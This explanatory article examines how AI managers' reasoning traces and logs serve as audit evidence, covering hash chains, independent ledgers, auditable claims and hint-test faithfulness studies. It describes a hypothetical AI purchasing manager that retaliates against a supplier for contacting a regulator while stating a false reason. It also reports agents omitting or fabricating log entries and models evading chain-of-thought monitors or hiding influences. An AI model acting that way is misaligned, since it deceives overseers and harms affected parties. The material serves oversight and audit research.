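# Reasoning traces and decision logs of AI managers as audit evidence

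## The records an AI-run firm leaves, and what an auditor asks of them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search a database, send an email or pay an invoice as well as write text. An AI manager is an agent that makes business decisions, such as buying, pricing, hiring or paying, without a person approving each one. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI managers make most of the operating decisions. Such a firm produces extensive records. Its agents generate text before they act, which developers call a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and the software around them logs what they then do.

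Auditors, regulators and courts often need to know why a firm did something as well as what it did. In an ordinary company, they can read the file and then question whoever made the decision. An AI manager can also answer questions, but it generates its answers after the event and may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning. This makes records from the time of the decision especially important. How useful they are as audit evidence, the information on which an auditor bases a conclusion, depends on who wrote them, who kept them and what the auditor wants to find out.

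### One order and its records

Suppose an AI manager does the purchasing for a small manufacturer and moves a $400,000 order from supplier A to supplier B. Its reasoning trace gives A's late deliveries as the reason, which would not look suspicious by itself. But the model's context, meaning all the text it had when it decided, also included an email reporting that A had complained about the firm to a regulator. The trace never mentions the email. If the AI switched suppliers because of the complaint, the firm punished A for going to the regulator, and the late deliveries, though real, do not explain the switch.

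The order leaves at least eight records.

| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context (instructions, order history, emails) | The firm's software assembles it | The firm, if it saves a copy; the model's provider, for a limited time | The firm's engineers; the AI manager, where it can edit its own notes |
| Reasoning trace | The model | The provider; the firm has an encrypted copy at most | The firm can delete its encrypted copy but cannot read or edit it |
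| Reasoning summary | Usually another model, run by the provider | The firm, if it asked for a summary and saved it | Anyone who can write to the firm's storage |
| Action log (the tool calls that cancel one order and place the other) | The firm's software | The firm | The firm's administrators; the AI manager, if its permissions reach the log |
| Decision log (inputs, options, stated reason, approval, outcome) | The AI manager fills in the entry | The firm | As for the action log |
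| Later report to the owner | The AI manager, days or weeks afterwards | The owner | The AI manager until it sends the report, then the owner |
| Payment record | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Email records | The mail gateway and the suppliers' own systems | The mail provider, A and B | Each holder, for its own copy |

The bank's entry and the suppliers' copies of the emails are independent records because the agent does not control the systems that produced them. They are hard to forge but show almost nothing about motive. The payment record contains an amount, a date and a payee. The cancellation email to A may give a reason, but the AI manager wrote it. The AI manager also wrote the trace, the decision log and the owner's report, and a summary only condenses what the model had already written. Every reason stated in the file therefore comes from the AI manager, whose reasons are in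 doubt.

A firm can easily neglect the prompt and context, the first row of the table, because they look like input rather than a record. Without them, no one would know that the model had been given the email about the complaint. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an agent has caused harm: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. The list includes the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. In one of the paper's examples, a programming agent fails to correct a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages. Similarly, if a purchasing agent's software cut the delivery table off halfway, the trace would cite A's late deliveries and leave out B's, and an auditor could find the gap only by checking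 the saved context.

The report to the owner deserves the most suspicion. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes a multi-step conversation in which the system carries forward the inputs and outputs from each step but discards the reasoning. Developers can send the reasoning back in, and many newer models from Anthropic keep it by default, but a firm that switches models partway through may lose it. An AI manager that writes up the month's purchasing may therefore be working from the action log and its own earlier entries, much as an outsider would.

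### What a reasoning trace is

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Developers train a reasoning model to produce working text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. The provider's software separates the trace from the answer, but the model computes the answer from text that includes the trace, which is why the trace can improve the result. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes Claude models restating a problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping the approaches that fail. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Agents also reason between tool calls, so the supplier decision might have one stretch of reasoning before the model looks up the delivery history, another after the figures come back and a third before it places the order.

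The same mechanism explains why a trace can omit what mattered. The email about the complaint is in the context, so it enters the calculation of every later token, in both the trace and the final choice, but nothing forces the model to mention everything that influences it. The trace and the order to B are both outputs of this computation. A reader can see that the trace came before the order and may have shaped it, but not how the network reached its choice.

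Some decisions have no trace. In the mode Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, the model decides whether a request needs reasoning and can skip it for a simple one. Providers have been removing customers' option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject requests that set reasoning effort to "none", and several recent Claude models reject the equivalent setting. These changes make a trace more likely to exist but don't give the firm access to it.

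### What the provider hands over

Most firms rent their models, which run on the provider's computers. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning trace from business customers on their standard hosted services. Customers can get only a summary, an encrypted block, or both.

Anthropic says that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes and which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas. Newer models return an empty field by default. With or without a summary, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back unchanged so that the model can continue where it left off. OpenAI also supplies summaries only to customers who opt in, and encrypted reasoning to those who request it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini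 models, with an encrypted "signature" for every reasoning step and an optional summary that may be blank.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic says it summarises thinking to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety.

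A firm may have fewer records than it expects. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's programming agent had saved on his own machine. He expected to find the agent's reasoning but found only a 600-character signature. He understood the documentation to offer the full text under an enterprise agreement. That option does not appear on Anthropic's current page, so a firm that needs raw traces would have to address access to them in its contract. Even a firm that requests summaries may not receive them. JD42, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reported on OpenAI's developer forum that one of the summary settings had stopped returning anything. This is a single user's report, but a purchasing system with the same fault would keep placing orders without recording its reasons.

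The customer can see how many tokens the model used for reasoning, because it is billed for them. In one sample response in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. An auditor with that record would know that the model had reasoned at length before giving a one-paragraph answer, but could not read the reasoning.

A firm might try to get around this by telling the AI manager to copy its reasoning into the decision log. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the response. The firm could ask for a short justification instead, but that would be text composed for a reader. Some Claude models also write brief progress updates between tool calls, saying what the agent has found and what it will do next. Anthropic describes these as written for the person watching and not as reasoning. But when a customer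 has reasoning summaries switched on, the updates arrive in the same format as the summaries and the customer cannot tell them apart, so an auditor could easily mistake one for the other.

An AI-run firm can save every reasoning trace in full if it runs a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss itself. Anyone can download the model's weights, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains where the raw reasoning appears in the output. The same page states that OpenAI's hosted models will not provide raw reasoning for the time being. A firm that runs its own model can also edit or delete any trace. A firm that has only an encrypted block from Claude cannot do this unnoticed if it ever has to send the block back, because Anthropic's system checks that the block came from Claude.

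### How long the provider keeps it

Thirty days is the most common retention period. According to its guide to data controls, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. By default, it keeps data from the Responses API, the interface it recommends for reasoning models, for at least 30 days. Some other services, including its agents endpoint, keep data until the customer deletes it. Customers with OpenAI's approval can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the monitoring logs and turns off default storage of responses.

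Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its Fable and Mythos models, which require 30 days' retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says instead that the company generally deletes them automatically within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. Under either rule, an auditor should expect no prompts or outputs from Anthropic after a month. The main exception for an AI-run firm is Anthropic's hosted agent service, which keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Google's guide describes a mode in which Google's servers manage the reasoning blocks, but gives no retention period.

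AI providers are under commercial pressure to keep less data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a way to watch for misuse of its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data, while Anthropic had imposed its 30-day rule on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers have good confidentiality reasons to want short retention, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who needs it later.

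If the AI manager moved the order in March and the auditor arrives the following January, the provider probably deleted its ordinary copy nine months earlier. The firm has to save its own copy of any records the law requires it to keep. If it saved the encrypted blocks, it may have the last copy of its manager's reasoning but be unable to read it.

### The auditor's four questions

The simplest question is whether the event happened, in this case whether the firm canceled its order with supplier A and placed one with supplier B. The bank and the two suppliers can settle that without the AI manager's account.

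The auditor next checks completeness, which is whether the system recorded everything. Perhaps the AI manager also looked up A's complaint on the regulator's website, using a tool that keeps no log. Each entry in the action log would then be true, but the file would lack the event that mattered most.

An auditor also asks about the record's integrity, meaning whether anyone has altered it since it was made. If someone added a line about late deliveries to the decision log after A's lawyer wrote to complain, that line would fail this test even if the delivery figures were accurate. Engineers can make later edits detectable.

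Finally, the auditor asks why the firm acted as it did. The answers to the other questions do not settle this, because the reason given in the trace could be false even if the firm proves that the trace is genuine and the file is complete and unaltered.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with agents that diagnose database faults. In one run, the agent checks a network component because it plans to go through the system layer by layer. In another, it checks the same component because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. The tool calls are identical in both runs. Similarly, two purchasing managers would leave identical action logs if they took the same actions, one because of late deliveries and the other because of the complaint.

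Their remedy is to have the agent record its intention, observation and inference at every step, which amounts to a detailed decision log. They concede that these entries are self-reported and that an agent may build a coherent story that does not reflect how it decided. They also propose logging the tool calls from outside the agent and comparing the two records. This would catch an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when it had queried Ashburn, or a purchasing manager that falsely claimed to have checked A's delivery history. It would miss a manager that did check the history but switched suppliers because of the complaint.

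### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

An auditor wants a trace to be *faithful*, a term from research on reasoning models that means its stated reasons are the factors that produced the decision. In the supplier case, the trace is faithful if the late deliveries would have moved the order to B even without the emailed complaint, all else equal. If the deliveries mattered but would not have been enough without the complaint, the trace names a real factor but is not faithful, because it omits another that the decision depended on.

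*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the trace can tell whether the behaviour has a given property. For example, if a firm has a rule against penalising suppliers for complaining to a regulator, monitorability is how well an auditor can tell from the traces whether the rule was broken.

A faithful trace may still not reveal a breach to an auditor. For example, an AI manager's trace might say only that line 14 of the sourcing notes applies and the order should go to B. Line 14 is an instruction the manager wrote for itself months ago to avoid suppliers that go to regulators. The trace gives the true cause of the decision, but only an auditor who also had the notes would see the breach. Monitorability therefore depends on what other records the auditor has as well as on the trace.

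Traces can also help an auditor find breaches even when the reasons they give are false. Suppose the AI manager writes in its trace that A's complaint is irrelevant and gives late deliveries as its reason, when in fact the complaint determined its decision. Suppose it has treated dozens of suppliers this way, mentioning a complaint whenever one sways it and at no other time. Every stated reason is false, but an auditor who pulls out the traces that mention a complaint will find every breach of the rule.

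Developers care about monitorability because they use automated monitors to check their models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which evaluators instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI saw no sign of models hiding a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI suggests that the risk may be confined largely to tasks that need little reasoning, but a routine purchase may well be such a task. The firm's auditor also has at best a summary of the text that OpenAI's monitors check.

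## What action logs can prove

An action log can help an auditor determine whether an event happened, whether the file is complete and whether anyone has altered it. How much the auditor can determine depends on what the firm has claimed. Suppose the manufacturer says that a person approves every large order. The auditor cannot check this without knowing which orders count as large, what counts as approval and which system records the approval.

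Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding.

"Our agent is safe" is too vague to check against a log. The manufacturer could instead claim that every order above $50,000 placed by its AI manager in March had the finance director's prior approval for that supplier and amount, under version 3 of the purchasing policy. It would then name the systems that record orders, approvals and payments. This approach comes from professional assurance, where accountants must check that suitable criteria exist and evidence can be obtained before they agree to vouch for a statement. The EU AI Act requires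 high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records settle a given claim.

Their decision rule has three possible verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* if the records show that any action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that the file includes every such action and that all of them complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. One unapproved order is enough to contradict the manufacturer's claim, even if half the file is missing.

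### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues restate this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

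The new claim is narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch at once. The records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows email to any address and includes an approval step, but it does not record what the agent sent in March, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

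In State B, all three logs agree about one email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to check every other delivery the same way.

In **State C**, the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its log records a confirmation of the email in its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. This contradicts the claim that the email was approved. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation entry, which shows only a click under a user's account.

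**State D.** The agent's log lists no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The missing log may have contained a valid grant, so the auditor cannot determine whether the email was a violation. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

An agent's log can carry valid signatures and pass every integrity check, yet list three external emails with attachments when the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No verdict on the fourth email is possible until another record shows who sent it.

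States C and E together show that an agent that logs its breaches is easier to catch than one that omits them, unless the gateway also records which program sent each message. The gateway proves that the press email went out, but because people can also use the agent's account, only the agent's log ties that email to the agent. If the agent had left the email out of its log, an auditor could not have told whether the agent sent it, as with the fourth email in State E.

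*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits by their independence and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is a fair warning about a log offered in the agent's defence, but it is too strong for State C, where the agent's own entry completes the case against it.

### Why support needs outside records

Zhao and colleagues also prove that an auditor cannot support a claim without certain kinds of evidence. In their model, the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their records but not invent them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot change those records.

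The proofs rest on the case where two different versions of events in March would leave the auditor with exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Any rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one version and "contradicted" in the other, so a rule that is never wrong has to return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this.

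The *coverage* condition requires evidence that would reveal any unrecorded violation. Suppose the agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent *c* without a grant and never logged it, so an auditor who reads only this log cannot support the claim that every external email had a valid grant. A gateway log solves the problem, but only if every external email has to pass through the gateway.

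The *authorization* condition requires independent evidence that a person approved the details that matter under the policy. If the manufacturer's approval system records "order to supplier B approved" without an amount, the entry would be the same whether the finance director had approved $40,000 or $400,000, so it cannot support a claim that she approved the larger sum.

The third condition separates *completeness* from *integrity*. Signatures and similar protections cover only the entries that the audited party submits. If the agent never logged email *c*, every signature is still valid, so the auditor has to test completeness against another record.

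These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee that an auditor can reach a verdict. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method, and they constructed the records in their case as a teaching example. They suggest a trial in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened log and count the right and wrong verdicts. They also assume, generously, that the audited party never invents an action. If an agent can fabricate entries, an auditor who finds a contradiction still needs independent evidence that the action took place.

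### Five entries in a hash chain

Engineers commonly protect a log's integrity with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives it too. In a hash chain, the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

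hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. Suppose the AI manager had logged the complaint as its reason for leaving supplier A:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 09:00, looks up the delivery history of A and B | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | 09:02, reads the purchasing inbox | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
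| e₃ | 09:03, decides to move the order; stated reason: A complained to the regulator | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
| e₄ | 09:04, cancels the order with A | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |
| e₅ | 09:05, places a $400,000 order with B | h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ e₅) |

In May, A's lawyer writes to the firm, and someone changes the reason in e₃ to late deliveries. The auditor recomputes the chain. The values for h₁ and h₂ match, but the hash computed from the altered e₃ differs from the stored h₃, so the auditor can detect the change.

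If the editor replaces only h₃ with the new value, the auditor will find a mismatch at h₄, because the software computed h₄ from the old h₃. But if the editor recomputes h₃, h₄ and h₅, which a computer can do almost instantly, the chain will pass every check. If the entries are signed, the editor also needs the signing key, which the firm may well hold.

A checkpoint lets an auditor detect this kind of rewriting. If the firm sent h₅ to its auditor in March, the rewritten chain will end in a different value from the auditor's copy, which the firm cannot change.

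Someone might instead delete e₅ and h₅, so that the log no longer shows the order to B. The remaining four entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in the file indicates that there was a fifth. An auditor who holds a copy of h₅ would notice that the chain ends before it. A checkpoint taken at h₄ would not help, because a checkpoint protects only the entries already in the log.

No checkpoint can reveal an event that the software never logged. If the manager made its unlogged visit to the regulator's website between e₂ and e₃, the software would compute h₃ from h₂ and e₃ as if the visit had not happened. Numbering the entries would not expose the visit either, because the software numbers only the entries it writes, so there would be no gap in the sequence.

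### A second record, tested

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these limits on working agent software. They altered the scaffolding of aider, a programming agent, so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The scaffolding's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger exposed the falsification every time. A process outside the scaffolding's control kept this ledger, which recorded all traffic with the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed.

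Records can also have gaps without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the software rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader, who had no way to tell them from the sound ones. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

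Neither AI models nor people could reliably detect tampering by reading records carefully. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked three AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. Two of the models each flagged 49% of the altered records, but one also flagged 5% of the clean records and the other 20%. The third flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

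Comparing the record with the ledger worked much better. The comparison counted ledger entries missing from the record as omissions, and record entries missing from the ledger as inventions or rewrites. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations. In the clean records, it flagged only tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

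A ledger of model traffic can also accurately record false information. In another experiment, the scaffolding changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model. Both the record and the model-side ledger then contained the false result. Only the test program's own record revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed. Similarly, if software altered delivery figures before giving them to an AI manager, an auditor would need the delivery system's own records to detect the change.

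Investigators could also check the ledger against the model provider's records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 new runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. Someone investigating a firm's purchase would have to request these copies before the provider deleted them. The experiments covered programming tasks of seven minutes or less, so they do not show how well the method would work for a manager that runs for months.

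Probably few firms have such a ledger. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made this assessment by reading the source code, and a model from a different company also found none.

### What current designs record

Researchers and engineers have proposed several agent log formats to address different problems. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is meant to settle disputes between organisations that do not trust each other's logs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) is meant to turn loosely written reasoning into entries that other software can check. Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record, the detailed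 decision log described earlier, has a related purpose.

| Design | What it keeps of the reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | The proposed action, without the reasoning behind it | Tests on synthetic logs, plus five real agent runs for speed |
| Agent Audit Trail | A hash of the reasoning | Draft specification with estimates of speed and storage |
| TRACE | The claim, its supporting evidence, the tests applied and the verdict | Proposal with worked illustrations |
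| Agent Execution Record | Intention, observation and inference at each step | Early deployment on one fault-diagnosis agent; evaluation planned |

The Flight Recorder has the most test results. Unlike in the five-entry example, each entry in its basic chain stores only the hash of the entry before it, so no hash covers the final entry until another is added. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the chain caught edits and deletions at every position except the last entry.

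The full system closes this gap by grouping entries into batches of 100 and combining their hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. An auditor can then check a single entry against the root using about seven other hashes, without reading the whole batch. The system publishes a value derived from each root on a public blockchain, where neither side in a dispute can change it. Publishing these values also exposes a firm that shows two people different versions of its log. Both versions are internally consistent, so the chain and the batches alone caught none of the ten cases of this kind, but comparing the logs with the published values caught them all.

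Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These results don't cover events that bypass the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The system also can't guarantee that records are trustworthy if it writes them after an attacker has taken over the computer.

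Sharif's draft focuses more on who writes an entry and when. The August 2026 revision requires every entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the software must record the authorization before it sends a message or moves money. The draft also recommends that a component other than the agent write the records in more secure deployments. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a separate draft, has the platform that runs the log sign its entries, so the agent never holds the signing key. Neither draft is a standard, and the IETF's page for Sharif's March version lists it as an individual submission with no IETF stream.

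To protect privacy, Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores hashes in their place. In an example from the March version of Sharif's draft, an agent approves a £500 transfer. The decision entry contains a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score of 0.97 and a note that the agent considered two alternatives, but does not identify them. If the firm later produced the reasoning, the auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was the same text, but the hash cannot recover reasoning that the firm has lost. A firm that rents its model usually doesn't receive the full trace, so it could hash only the summary or the encrypted block.

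The designers disagree about whether to log reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. In the supplier case, an auditor would want to know how the complaint email influenced the decision. But ordinary logging software can only establish that the email reached the model, so evidence of its influence would have to come from the model's own account.

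TRACE would make that account easier to check. Its central rule is that an agent must write a structured record before it saves a memory, approves a plan or makes any other lasting change. The purchasing manager would have to state its claim (perhaps that B will deliver more reliably than A), cite the delivery figures and list any missing evidence. If the firm's software had cut off B's half of the table, the record could expose the gap and delay the order. Chang and Chang give the example of a flood-rescue planner that is confident about a route its data do not support. The record puts the plan on hold until a drone has checked the route. They present this as an illustration and leave experiments to future work.

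Vispute and Kadam's method for checking tool calls from outside the agent gives each investigation a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The score covers only the agent's actions, so a false reason for an action would not lower it. They plan to have experts judge whether the stated intention was correct in 50 randomly chosen steps, but have not reported results.

### A reason fixed in advance

In all these designs, a signed and independently timestamped record can prove at most that a stated reason existed by a given time, not that it caused the decision. Two purchasing managers with different motives can leave identical logs, including the same stated reasons. If someone claimed that the complaint made no difference, an auditor with only those logs would have to call the claim undecidable, by the same argument that Zhao and colleagues use for missing emails.

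The designers' best answer is that recording a reason before the outcome makes it harder to invent one afterwards. Sharif applies this argument to approvals, noting that a refusal logged only after the action is no evidence that anyone enforced it. Vispute and Kadam make a similar case for recording reasons at each step, partly because an explanation extracted later may be a rationalisation.

Recording the reason early protects against hindsight. If the manager cited late deliveries in March and an outside party timestamped the entry, the firm cannot have made up that reason in response to the lawyer's letter in May. But the manager had already read about the complaint in March, so it could have written a convincing excuse before placing the order. In Sharif's payment example, the agent records its decision ten milliseconds before the payment begins, but this timing doesn't show whether the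 recorded reasoning produced the decision.

Even the sequence of events can be difficult to prove. In Sharif's format, the software that writes an entry also states whether the entry came before the action, and an outside timestamp is optional. The Flight Recorder publishes one value for every 100 events, so the reason and the order would probably fall in the same batch. The published value would show that both existed by a certain time, but not which came first. To prove that the reason came first, the firm would need an outside timestamp on it from before the bank's record of the payment. The firm would also have to show that it kept only one log, since a firm with two could have given late deliveries as the reason in one and price in the other, then produced whichever suited it.

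A properly timestamped reason is still useful because the firm cannot replace it unnoticed. If the auditor finds that B's deliveries were even later than A's, the manager may give price as the real reason, but the March entry will show that it gave a different one at the time.

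## Controlled experiments on whether written reasoning names the real cause

An auditor cannot tell from a finished log whether the stated reason caused the decision. Researchers can get more direct evidence because they can introduce a cause themselves. If a model changes its answer when researchers add one sentence to the question, that sentence probably caused the change, and they can check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. This is the hint test, a common way to measure whether traces are faithful.

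### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose traces he could read. He used 498 four-option multiple-choice questions. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Each model first answered every question without a hint. Young then asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, which he picked at random. In one version, the prompt stated that an expert professor at Stanford believed the answer was C. If a model that had chosen A now chose C, Young counted the case as influenced. He dropped the case if the model stayed with A or moved to D. A classifier, meaning software that sorts texts into categories, then read the trace of each influenced case and decided whether it acknowledged the hint. The result is a simple fraction:

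faithfulness rate = influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

If the trace argues for C on chemical grounds and never mentions the professor, the case counts as unfaithful, even if the chemistry sounds convincing. In the supplier case, the emailed complaint would correspond to the hint, and the late deliveries to the chemical argument.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had swayed it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length did not show that an explanation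 was complete. Young found no consistent link between length and faithfulness across the 12 models he tested.

### What the traces acknowledged

Young made 41,832 runs. Five of his six hints were added text, and these swayed the models in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate at 89.9% and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest at 39.7%. The kind of hint affected the rate nearly as much as the model did.

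| Hint | What the prompt stated | Influenced cases | Trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose C when it answered this question before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone got C from the answer key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

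The sixth hint always put the target answer first. It influenced the models in only 186 cases, and Young left it out of these rates because it gave a text classifier nothing to detect.

The traces omitted social pressure most often and cheating least often, though Young had expected them to omit subtle hints most often. He suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, which would make them more likely to discuss a stolen answer key than a professor's opinion. He also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

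If this pattern carries over to business, an auditor reading a trace would be more likely to find a blatantly improper influence than an ordinary-looking one. The low rate for consistency is a particular problem for an AI-run firm, because an AI manager often has its earlier decisions in its context. It might stay with supplier B mainly because its notes show it chose B last time, and Young's result suggests that the trace would often give some other reason.

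A model's average rate can also mislead, because acknowledgment varies widely by type of hint. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, acknowledged the hint in 84.9% of the cases where one influenced its answer, but in only 16.7% of those where the hint was an answer it had supposedly given earlier. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints that swayed it but 24.2% of the professor hints. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Newer models did in the two families where Young could compare an older model with its successor, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

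### The rate depends on the classifier

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. He gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces, so that only the method of classification varied. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found acknowledgments of the hint in 74.4% of the traces. The second used the same search, then passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, and found acknowledgments in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and found that 69.7% did. The phrase-search figure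 is the least reliable, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies a rate of about 82%.

Most of the disagreement concerned the professor's suggestion. The combined classifier counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, the combined classifier accepted the trace and Sonnet rejected it; the reverse happened twice. A trace that reads "the professor suggested C, but let me work it out" and then argues independently for C would pass a phrase search. Sonnet could reject it because it mentions the professor without giving the suggestion as a reason for the answer.

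An auditor needs something closer to Sonnet's standard. If an AI manager mentions the complaint in its trace, dismisses it and gives late deliveries as the reason, a phrase search would still score the trace as faithful. But a stricter judge can also be wrong, and in *Lie to Me* Young checked his classifiers against each other, not against human-labelled cases.

The choice of classifier affects which model ranks as most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined classifier but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These results contradict Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings stay stable across the two classifiers. A firm that chose its AI manager by its published faithfulness rate could pick a different model depending on which classifier's results it used.

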